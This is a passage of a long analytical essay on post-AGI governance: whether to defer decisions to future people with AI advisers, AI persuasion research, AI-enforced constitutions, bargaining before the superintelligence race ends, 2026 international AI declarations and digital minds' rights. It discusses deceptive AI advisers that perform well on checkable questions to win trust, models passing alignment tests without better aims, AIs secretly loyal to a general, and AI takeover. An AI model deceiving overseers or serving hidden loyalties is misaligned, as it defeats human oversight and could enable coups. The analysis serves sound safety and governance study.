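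Finally, a five-year saver can prepare for particular occasions, for example by training lawyers in the rights of digital minds or paying for draft treaties before the diplomats meet. They also have to be able to act fast. If governments settled an important question in six weeks, a foundation that took six months to approve a grant would miss it, even if it had saved enough money and planned to spend it in the right decade.

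## Whether to leave decisions to wiser people with AI advisers

People who want to save influence for later and those who want to use it today disagree first about who would make better decisions. Savers expect people after AGI to know far more than we do and to have AI advisers better than any human expert, so they would leave those people as many large decisions as possible, along with the money to act on them. Their critics doubt that the decisions can be postponed that long, or that the people who make them will be wiser.

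### What waiting is worth

The case for waiting rests on the value of information. Someone facing a choice can often give something up to learn more first. The most they should give up is the expected value of their best choice with the information, minus that of their best choice without it. MacAskill's example follows this reasoning. In it, we would choose rightly 60% of the time and a later person 80%, so if a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, handing the choice over is worth up to 0.2.

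That figure assumes that the decision will still be open when the later person gets to it, and that they will want what we want. If either is uncertain, we have to multiply 0.8 by both probabilities:

| Chance the decision is still open | Chance the later person shares our aims | Value of waiting | Gain over deciding now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.72 | 0.12 |
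| 90% | 90% | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 100% | 0.60 | none |
| 85% | 85% | 0.58 | −0.02 |

The gain from waiting disappears when the probability that the later person shares our aims, multiplied by the probability that no one else settles the matter first, falls to 75%. If the later person certainly shares our aims, but each year there is a 5% chance that someone else settles the matter first, waiting is worthwhile for at most five years.

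In the table, a lost decision is worth nothing, which is too pessimistic if other people might settle it well. If they had a 30% chance of doing so, waiting would be worthwhile until the two probabilities multiplied to 60%. So people should be less willing to wait if they expect a bad result without their involvement than if they think things will probably turn out tolerably.

Waiting also produces knowledge only if somebody does research in the meantime. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, the economist argued that it was too early to put much effort into the risks from AI. He said we would know more later, so anyone who wanted to spend resources early needed a compelling reason. He was right that researchers would learn a lot, since they now have far more capable models to study. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, still found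 no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. If everyone had followed Hanson's advice, researchers would have less earlier work to build on.

### The long reflection and viatopia

The most ambitious proposal for waiting is the long reflection, which Toby Ord and MacAskill have both promoted. Humanity would postpone large irreversible projects, such as settling other star systems, until the reflection was over. Ord suggested in 2020 that it might take centuries or more, and MacAskill said in a 2018 interview that it might take a million years.

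MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, which he calls viatopia. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) defines it as an intermediate stage from which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia would look like. MacAskill compares us to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

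He also defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge it from today. For example, a society with a 60% chance of a future 90% as good as the best feasible outcome, and a 40% chance of a worthless one, would qualify because its expected value is 54% of the best feasible outcome's.

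A viatopian would try to secure what a society needs whatever it is aiming for, such as material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. They would also want to keep many futures possible and organise public debate so that better arguments win. This approach is meant as an alternative to two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but MacAskill thinks later generations would find any utopia we designed today abhorrent. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them little help in deciding whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for thought.

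In reply to the essay, David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. MacAskill's list is a partial answer, since nearly everyone's idea of a good future requires avoiding a nuclear war. But the definition depends on the value of what comes afterwards, so people who disagree about that will also disagree about which societies qualify. Another reader proposed a market economy with strong competition law and taxes on harmful side effects. Ord replied that even a perfectly functioning market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which is compatible with billions living in poverty. A large redistribution of wealth might also be needed, and people would have to agree on its size.

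Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objected to the long reflection. If nobody may do anything irreversible until the debate is over, somebody has to be able to stop everyone who tries. Such an authority would have to be powerful and stifling, and last as long as the reflection did. Its leaders might also decide that the debate should never end.

One participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of the objection, replied that the dispute is really about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future society of copied human minds that would contain very little of what people now value, and he doesn't seem to find it undesirable. Someone who isn't trying to make the future good by present human standards has little reason to want a long reflection. This may explain why Hanson worries so little about the alternative to a long reflection,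 but it doesn't answer his objection, because people who care strongly about present values have even more to lose from an authority that suppresses those values.

A shorter reflection is a better answer. MacAskill now says that with so much AI thinking available, reflection might not take very long in calendar time, and that a viatopia need not be defined as long-lasting. If an authority had a 1% chance each year of making its power permanent, the chance that it would have done so would be about 5% after five years and one-half after about 70. People could also restrict a few irreversible acts, such as launching interstellar probes, and leave everything else alone. That would require much less power than managing a whole civilisation, although the authority would still have to be strong enough to stop the richest company or country on Earth.

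However, shortening the reflection brings back the problem of human time. AIs might finish a million years of argument in a year, but people would still have only that year to understand it and decide whether they agreed. In a very short reflection, AIs would do the reflecting and humans would accept the result, so it would depend heavily on how far people could trust the AIs.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a separate worry, that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This is somewhat plausible, because people find out they are wrong when they build things but may not if they only debate. A society that kept doing science and trying out different ways of living on Earth would avoid much of this danger, but it might also keep inventing technologies that its authority had to control.

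### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

Some people would leave nearly everything except AI safety until later. They argue that a superintelligence with bad goals will take over and make our other preparations irrelevant, while one with good goals can solve our other problems better than we could. This is the argument for waiting, with the later person's 80% raised to nearly 100%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one example is searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon find drugs much faster, extra effort today helps only the patients who would otherwise have to wait for AI. Those patients may have a very good reason to want the research now, but a longtermist has little reason to fund it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think preparing for advanced nanotechnology can mostly wait too, because the technology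 will probably come late in the intelligence explosion. They would still like a few people to become experts in case it affects other problems sooner.

Preventing a small group of people from seizing power can't be left until later. The group could succeed with only moderately capable AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than an AI takeover, because AIs can take power more easily when they are helping people who already have considerable power. If the group succeeded, others couldn't use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. In terms of the table, the chance that the decision stays open would be close to zero.

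Other problems arise later but have to be dealt with early. The rules countries are now setting for autonomous weapons may affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last major one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Some bargains are possible only before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. In all these cases, better advice would arrive too late for people to use it.

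Even where decisions can wait for better AI advice, institutions take time to change. Political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, and replacing one can take months or years. If the wrong person is in charge when superintelligence arrives, its advice may help them do the wrong thing more effectively. Training also takes time, so officials who start learning about digital minds or space law during the intelligence explosion may not know enough to judge even good advice.

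Finally, the wrong people may have access to AI advisers, or the advisers may give bad advice. Access to superintelligent advice could range from only the leaders of AI companies to anyone who wants to download it. MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out in 2025 that American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public. Leaders may also ignore advice they dislike. They can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty or politics. Such leaders would probably prefer an AI that flattered them to one that argued with them.

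These last problems suggest that donors could spend money now on making good AI advice available sooner, rather than making the decision themselves or simply waiting for someone else to make it. A donor could help governments buy secure AI systems, or collect the data an AI would need to give good advice on a particular treaty, without knowing what that advice should be. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting useful advice even a few months earlier could be enormously valuable during such fast change.

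### Persuasive advice and true advice

AI advisers could make people wiser by correcting their errors, or only make them more confident. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI changes people's minds. The 6,923 participants held nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about political questions. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it nearly 5 points further. After about eight hours of practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the debaters were still about 4 points behind.

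The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups they compared, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

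This weakens the case for expecting later people to be wiser because they will have talked to AIs. A person could feel much better informed after a conversation while holding more false beliefs. The AI's effect does fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later. So one misleading conversation would probably do little harm to a debate that lasted decades, but it could do a lot of harm if people voted on a constitution the following week. In a real debate, the AI could also talk to people again.

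The experiments are weaker evidence about governments. Each participant talked to one persuader, with no rival to point out mistakes, while a legislator's advisers might use different AIs to check one another. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders. AI persuasion can also help people give up false beliefs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an older model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

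Whether later deliberators benefit will therefore depend a good deal on which companies supply the AIs and what they train them to do. If listeners can't detect false claims, someone else has to keep the AIs from making them. Suppliers also have a great deal of influence even when everyone has equal access to the AIs, because they can choose which positions their models will argue for.

### Whether people could trust the advisers

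An AI adviser might also have aims of its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. The reviewers, who work at METR, gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

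Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. They agreed because today's models have limited ability, which is a good reason to feel safe with those models but no reason to trust a superintelligence. People who plan to leave decisions to later humans with superintelligent advisers need evidence of good aims, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that kind of evidence weak.

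Anthropic's researchers report similar difficulties. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An AI that gives honest advice about tax law might not be honest about the rights of AIs, a subject on which it has had little training and in which it may have a stake. Reading the model's written reasoning may not reveal the problem, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Lindsey's team is trying to inspect what happens inside the models instead. Cotra adds that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has improved its aims or only taught it to pass the tests.

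An adviser doesn't have to be fully trustworthy to be useful. Suppose people would choose rightly 85% of the time with an honest AI adviser and only 10% of the time with a deceptive one. They would then do better than our 60% as long as the chance of deception was below one-third. That calculation is reasonable for a single decision that people can later correct. It is much less reassuring if every government and company consults copies of the same model, because they would all make the same mistake at once and might rely on that model to check for mistakes.

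This is a reason to use AI advice first where people can check it. Mathematicians can have a computer verify each step of a proof, and forecasters can compare predictions with what happens. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, a good record on such questions could justify some trust on harder ones. But nobody has a comparable way to verify advice about what a civilisation should value, and a deceptive adviser would have a strong reason to do well on the questions people could check.

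### Knowing more and wanting better things

Even perfectly honest advice wouldn't guarantee better decisions. An adviser can tell a ruler how much a prisoner is suffering, and the ruler may not care. MacAskill's European in 1600 lacked facts about asteroids and disease, but also thought slavery was natural. More knowledge would have supplied the missing facts, but might not have changed their mind about slavery.

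In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. They call this "WAM-convergence" (widespread, accurate and motivational) and think it is unlikely. Any one of the three conditions could fail even if the other two held. For example, people might all agree on something false, or learn the truth but prefer to look after themselves. Suppose reflection had an 80% chance of finding the right answer, and people in power then had a 50% chance of caring enough to act on it. The later decision would have a 40% chance of going well. If deciding now had a 60% chance, it would be better than waiting, even if the question were certain to stay open.

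Moorhouse and MacAskill are not persuaded by arguments from present moral agreement or past moral progress. One reason for caution is that much of today's agreement is about things useful for almost any purpose. A monk and a banker may both vote for a new hospital, because both need to be healthy, and still want different things done with another galaxy. As people become able to get more of what they want, such differences could matter more.

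*Convergence and Compromise* leaves open the possibility of a great future, which it compares to powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Likewise, a civilisation that tried to find the best future might succeed even if it would never have got there by accident. The comparison is a reason to try, but engineers could tell that a design was wrong when the plane crashed, while moral reformers get no such obvious evidence of their mistakes.

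People might not all need to agree. If most of them cared mainly about life near home and a minority cared about using distant resources well, the minority could trade some of its share of nearby resources for a larger share of distant ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such bargains could produce very good outcomes, but that threats could cancel the gains or make the result worse than having no bargain at all. For example, someone could threaten to create large numbers of suffering minds unless the minority met their demands. A minority that cared more about preventing such suffering would be easier to threaten.

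Our aims may be wrong, which gives savers a good reply to the demand that later people share them. If we could pass a decision to people who had corrected our moral errors, we should want to, even though they would disagree with us. The European in 1600 would have been wrong to withhold money from us because we oppose slavery. The later person might even be an AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub 2025) considered whether to trust what the older model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection, or what a typical human would want. He thought it was a close call and that he would probably pick Claude, though he remained very worried about aligning future models.

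But not every change of values is a correction, and to tell which ones are, we could look at how people came to their new views. British opponents of slavery often argued from Christian principles that a European in 1600 already accepted, so that person might have come to see the change as a correction. A change would be much harder to defend if it happened because a government designed children to be loyal, or because one company's AI made 37 claims for every 12 that its opponents could make.

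The computer scientist Wei Dai, replying to MacAskill's essay on viatopia, doubts that this solves the problem, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks we may need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is so convincing that everyone accepts it. Requiring this for every decision seems too demanding, since people often agree that a debate was fair without agreeing about who won. But such disagreement is a serious problem for irreversible decisions, because the losing side would have to accept the result forever. A donor who doubts their own values therefore has good reason to help keep irreversible decisions open, but much less reason to assume that whoever eventually makes them will have better values.

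## Constitutional settlements after AGI

The rules people adopt for governing a world with AGI will largely determine whether irreversible decisions remain undecided. Those rules could be a formal constitution, a set of treaties, or the by-laws of whichever company or government project builds superintelligence.

The rules for who controls AGI could matter more than the arrival of AGI itself. Suppose the same company builds the same system on the same day in two worlds, but its chief executive has the final say over what the system does in one and needs the agreement of a court and several governments in the other. Those worlds could end up differing much more than two worlds with identical rules in which AGI arrived five years apart. However, if the gatekeeping argument is right, someone who influences the race to AGI may also influence the settlement.

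### What the rules would have to cover

Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* describes constitutions as attempts to make power costly to abuse, above all by dividing it. In existing states, much of the cost comes from soldiers and officials who may refuse an illegal order. A settlement for a world with AI soldiers and officials would have to replace that check, and it would need rules on at least four matters:

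- Who holds force. Whoever commands the AI police and soldiers can overturn every other rule. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it.
- Who may amend the rules. If nobody can, the drafters' mistakes are permanent. If the current leaders can do it alone, they can abolish the limits on themselves.
- Who counts as a member. The members might be states, living people, or people and AIs together, and if digital minds had votes they could soon outnumber everyone else.
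- How AI systems are bound to the rules. A law against coups is of little use if the army's AIs obey whoever gives the orders.

AI companies already publish documents they call constitutions. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) discusses Claude's constitution, which Anthropic revised in January. It guides the behaviour of one company's models, and that company can revise it again, so it is very different from a settlement between people who do not trust one another.

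A settlement could still grow out of such a document. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, explains how an AGI project might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. The project has to train its superintelligence to follow somebody's instructions or some set of principles, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final word, including on unclear cases and changes to the principles. If superintelligent labour soon made up more than 99% of the economy, the board would be deciding what happened to the world, and governments would regain power only if the board chose to hand it back. The board would have this much power only if the intelligence explosion were rapid and sustained. If competitors caught up within months, it would be one power among several.

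Voting rules that lawyers wrote for a research project could therefore become enormously important. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, including the United States, over an American government project, regulated private companies or a project led by the United Nations. One reason, MacAskill says in Wiblin's interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), is that any single democracy might become authoritarian, but several are unlikely to all do so.

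How well a multinational AGI project protects against authoritarian control depends on its voting rule. Suppose that three countries run the project and each has an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian. If the project needs unanimous consent, authoritarian governments can direct it only if all three countries become authoritarian, which has a probability of 0.8%. If it decides by majority, two are enough, and the probability rises to 10.4%. The real risks would be higher, because the same technology would tempt all three governments at the same time. Unanimity would also let one authoritarian member block everything the others wanted to do.

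### How AIs could enforce a constitution indefinitely

In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes four steps a dominant country or coalition could take to make a constitution last. He takes the argument from *AGI and Lock-in*.

The dominant power would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal. The training might fail without anyone noticing, and even perfect training would leave the drafters' errors in place. An AGI that faithfully enforced a ban on cruel punishment would still have to decide whether the ban covers deleting a copy of a digital mind, which the drafters may never have considered.

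The AGI would then need a way to enforce the constitution. It could run the country itself, or every military and police AI could have orders to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building AIs that don't, and to refer disputes to the AGI. This is probably the most dangerous step, because whoever installs the system could keep control of it. *How to Make the Future Better* draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar about AI-enabled coups, which warns that AIs could have secret loyalties nobody can detect. A general could publicly support an excellent constitution while engineers secretly trained the army's AIs to obey the general in a crisis. The surveillance used to find disloyal AIs would also be very useful to a dictator.

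Next, the power would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places. If each of five sites had an independent 10% chance of being destroyed in a century, the chance of losing all five would be one in 100,000, and people could lower it further by replacing lost copies. But the sites might not be independent. For example, a contractor who maintained all five could alter every copy or the software that loads them.

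Finally, the enforcers would reload the original AGI from time to time to check whether newer AIs still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. The comparison also suggests how the check could fail. Madison would need a great deal of explanation before he could say whether a social media company had violated the freedom of the press, and whoever briefed him could steer his answer. An old AGI judging a far more capable successor would also need such explanation, and could be steered in the same way.

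The copies and checks preserve whatever the original training produced, so a mistake in training could last as long as the constitution. The four steps would not all have to work perfectly at first, because a regime that had reached lock-in escape velocity could improve its methods later.

Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, without a world government. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs had been trained to uphold the treaty, which would require much better ways of reading an AI's internal workings than researchers have now. MacAskill thinks both sides might want some such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the losses from war and economic conflict.

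### How long ordinary constitutions last

Ordinary constitutions are short-lived by comparison. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) identified 792 new national constitutions between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. By their estimate, half of all constitutions end by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years. According to The Local, Ginsburg and Melton found that only 14 of about 900 constitutions had lasted a hundred years.

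If half of all constitutions end within 18 years, their average risk of ending is about 4% a year. For a constitution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to stay at about one in 1.4 million, roughly 55,000 times lower. An AI-enforced constitution would therefore have to be far more secure than the American or Norwegian constitution, and stay that way for far longer than anyone could test.

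Elkins and colleagues trace the end of most constitutions to leaders who want more power than the constitution allows. A leader's success depends on whether other people resist, and each person is safest giving in unless many others resist too. Written rules help people resist together because everyone can see when the leader has broken them. Flexibility also helps constitutions last, because leaders can amend them instead of discarding them. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he annulled it in 1937. Several later Latin American presidents, including one in Brazil, got their legislatures to relax term limits, and their constitutions survived. In the statistical model, a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend.

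AI enforcement would change both parts of this explanation. Citizens would no longer have to coordinate their resistance, because AI soldiers enforcing the constitution would have refused to help Vargas. A constitution would also no longer need flexibility to survive. Until now, countries have tended to discard constitutions that were too rigid for changing times, but AIs could keep a rigid constitution in force even if it no longer suited the country. Its drafters would therefore have to provide for the changes that coups and revolutions used to bring about.

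The figures probably exaggerate how quickly political arrangements change. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, compared with 0.98 between versions before and after an amendment. Many provisions therefore carry over into the next constitution. Only about half of new constitutions came within three years of a change of regime. Either the constitution or the ruling group can change several times while the other stays in place.

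### The bargain before anyone knows who will win

The main reason to prepare a late settlement early is that the parties may no longer be willing to share once one of them has won. MacAskill argues that, for the leader, a guaranteed 80% of the wealth available after superintelligence is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing, because that wealth would be so great.

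The weaker side faces the same kind of choice, between a guaranteed 20% of all resources and a 20% chance of getting everything. Both give it 20% on average, so a party that valued every additional unit equally would be indifferent between them. But most people get less from each extra unit as they grow richer. They would gain far more from their first million dollars than from their tenth, so they are risk-averse and prefer the guarantee.

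A simple formula shows how much room this leaves for a deal. Suppose that each side values a share of resources at the square root of that share. The weaker side then values a certain 20% at about 0.45, and a 20% chance of everything at only 0.2. It would accept any certain share above 4%, since the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. The leader, with an 80% chance of winning, would accept any certain share above 64%. Their minimum demands add up to 68%, so they have the other 32% to bargain over. The room for a deal shrinks as the leader becomes surer of winning:

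| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | none |

Self-interest might lead a contender to accept a share rather than gamble on winning the race, but once it has won everything, self-interest gives it no reason to hand any of it over. The winner might still share its wealth out of generosity, especially since giving away 1% of an enormous economy might make everyone else rich. But it could do that and still keep complete control of the army and the rules.

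Overconfidence also makes a deal harder. If the leader thinks it has a 95% chance of winning and its rival thinks its own chance is 50%, their minimum demands come to about 115% of everything, so no split can satisfy both. Certainty alone is worth nothing to a party that values resources in proportion to their amount, perhaps because it wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with its preferred kind of life. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill gives the example of a misaligned AI with this attitude and an even chance of taking over a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. People would have to offer it $500 trillion to keep the peace. Such parties might still bargain if fighting would destroy resources. If a contest would destroy a tenth of all resources, the leader in the 80% case would expect to get 72% of the original total by fighting and the other side 18%, leaving 10% to divide.

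The harder problem is making the winner keep its promise. Countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, have leverage only while AI development depends on them. A joint project could give several countries control of the AI from the start, provided none could copy it and continue alone. An AI-enforced treaty could bind the winner most securely, but it needs mature technology, and by the time that exists, one side may already be far ahead and less willing to make the bargain.

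Early preparation could narrow that gap. While the result of the race is still uncertain, governments could negotiate the shares, agree how inspectors would verify compliance, and fund research on reading AIs' internal workings. They could then put enforcement in place as soon as it was technically possible. A donor who expects a late settlement still has good reason to fund this work early, because by the time there is a winner, the losing side would have lost its bargaining power.

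### A convention to write the rules

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, calls for an international convention at the start of the intelligence explosion, which could be an occasion for such a bargain. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold, guided by AI benchmarks and economic indicators, and an expert panel would decide when the world had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for one month and call the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well.

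The delegates would draft treaties on limits to further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy once armies no longer need people. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before any country is far more powerful than the rest, so that the others still have bargaining power. But it should come late enough for politicians to see what is happening and for AI to help with the drafting.

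The most serious objection is that the United States might soon be able to ignore the treaties it had signed. MacAskill replies that it might honour them anyway, or that the treaties could require an international project to carry out all further development. The second reply is much better, but a month is very little time to set up such a project, given that governments spent nine years negotiating the Law of the Sea. The pause would also have to cover research. Otherwise it would gain very little time, as with Anthropic's six-week delay.

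MacAskill considers immediate regulation of each issue the strongest alternative. He answers that a date for negotiations, even an uncertain one, would encourage people to work on those issues beforehand. This happened in 1787, when James Madison studied earlier confederacies for months before the convention in Philadelphia, and Virginia's delegates drafted a plan while they waited for enough others to arrive. One reader of the proposal suggested that countries might also make large concessions because they did not expect an intelligence explosion and so never expected to have to honor them. That could make agreement easier, but governments that signed for this reason would have a strong motive to back out later.

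The proposal is only a sketch, and MacAskill said he did not currently plan to develop it further. In the interview with Wiblin, he compared his broader aim, viatopia, to the American Constitutional Convention. He thinks people should lock in a process of deliberation that allows experiments, and leave the outcome open.

The American example is only partly reassuring. Delegates who design a process also distribute power. The Constitution prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the slave trade, and it still prohibits taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The delegates also ignored their instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation, which is why Elkins and colleagues classify the result as a replacement. Governments that sent delegates to a convention on superintelligence could not be sure that the delegates would keep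 to the agenda, but a convention bound to an agenda written before AGI might miss the most important problems.

### Agreements with an expiry date

*How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson likewise thought every constitution should expire after nineteen years, writing to Madison that "The earth belongs always to the living generation". Elkins and colleagues note in the *Conclusion* to their book that constitutions have lasted almost exactly that long.

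Jefferson argued that constitutions should expire after nineteen years because mortality tables indicated that about half the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. That reasoning would need revision if people stopped ageing or AIs became citizens. Nineteen years could also be far too long during an intelligence explosion. MacAskill suggests that an agreement might instead expire after AIs had done a certain amount of computation.

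His best example of a temporary agreement that worked is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Intelsat's members could safely wait for a permanent agreement because none of them was likely to take over the world first. After AGI, a country that gained most from a temporary agreement might become strong enough to dictate the next one. The drafters would also have to decide what happens if talks fail. If a temporary ban on claiming star systems simply lapsed, whoever could launch first would benefit from blocking its renewal. It would be safer to keep the ban in force until the parties agreed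 on a replacement, though those who liked the ban would have a reason to delay. AI enforcement could help, because an AI that reliably upheld an agreement could also reliably end it on the agreed date.

### International declarations in autumn 2026

The governments that have taken up AI risk this autumn have mostly agreed on principles. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a signatory could claim to comply while doing very little. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

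Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact binds nobody so far, and G20 declarations have no legal force. Its advantage over the Paris Call is that the G20 includes both the United States and China.

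On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot compel them to. Even if they met the deadline, the framework would arrive in late 2027. The AI Futures Project expects that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers by then.

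None of these initiatives would determine who commands AI armies, who may amend the rules or how the winner of the race must share what it gains. They could still help with a later settlement, since inspectors who had tested companies' models under a voluntary scheme would have useful experience if a treaty made inspection compulsory. Existing proposals for binding agreements lack support. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose to prohibit dangerous AI research and verify compliance. They believe this would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

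## Decisions about the rights of digital minds

Most of the individuals who live under a settlement after AGI may be digital minds. Rules about their treatment would then govern most lives, and rules about their property and votes could determine who holds most of the wealth and political power.

Digital minds could multiply quickly because people can copy software. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) points out that population growth that would take humans centuries could take digital minds a fraction of a human lifetime. A human baby needs about twenty years of care and schooling before it can start work, while a copy of an adult mind can start at once. A digital mind may also cost far less to support than a human and could think thousands of times as fast.

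In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the 95% range covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they are conscious. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that a political dispute is coming than that billions of digital minds will be able to suffer.

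For these decisions to be hinges, the rules would have to last as well as affect many digital minds. They might last because AIs enforced a constitution that contained them, or because owners had trained digital minds to prefer servitude and nobody was left to object.

### Creation, protection and power

People often discuss "AI rights" as one question, but it contains at least three decisions:

- Which minds people may create. A law could ban conscious AI for a time, limit the number of copies, or forbid minds that are likely to be miserable.
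- What protection digital minds get. They might have a right not to be tortured, for instance, or a right to be switched off if they ask.
- Whether digital minds may own property and vote.

Existing law already grants protections and powers separately. It protects dogs from cruelty without letting them vote, and it lets companies own property although few people think companies are conscious. Decisions about creating digital minds, protecting them and giving them power may also come at different times. AI companies decide what to create whenever they train a model. Protection becomes urgent once there is a realistic chance that a system can suffer, and the decision about voting could be left until digital minds take part in society as independent agents.

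### One vote per copy

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that most power would go to whichever digital minds copied themselves fastest if every running copy had a vote, which is the obvious democratic rule. Suppose a country has 10 million voting citizens, and an AI system starts with 1,000 copies and doubles them every week. After 13 weeks there are 1,000 × 2¹³ copies, or about 8.2 million. After 14 weeks there are 16.4 million, so the copies outnumber the citizens during the fourteenth week. In a country with ten times as many citizens, this would take only about three weeks longer.

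The system's owner might only have to run the copies on polling day. If running a copy for a day cost a dollar, $10 million would buy 10 million voters. A minimum voting age would make this more expensive, because the owner would have to run the copies until they were old enough, but it would only postpone the result.

Welfare payments have the same problem. A government that pays 10 million citizens $20,000 a year spends $200 billion. If it divided that sum equally among citizens and copies, each would get about $7,600 a year after 14 weeks of doubling and about $735 after 18. A human could not live on $735 a year, though a digital mind might live comfortably on it.

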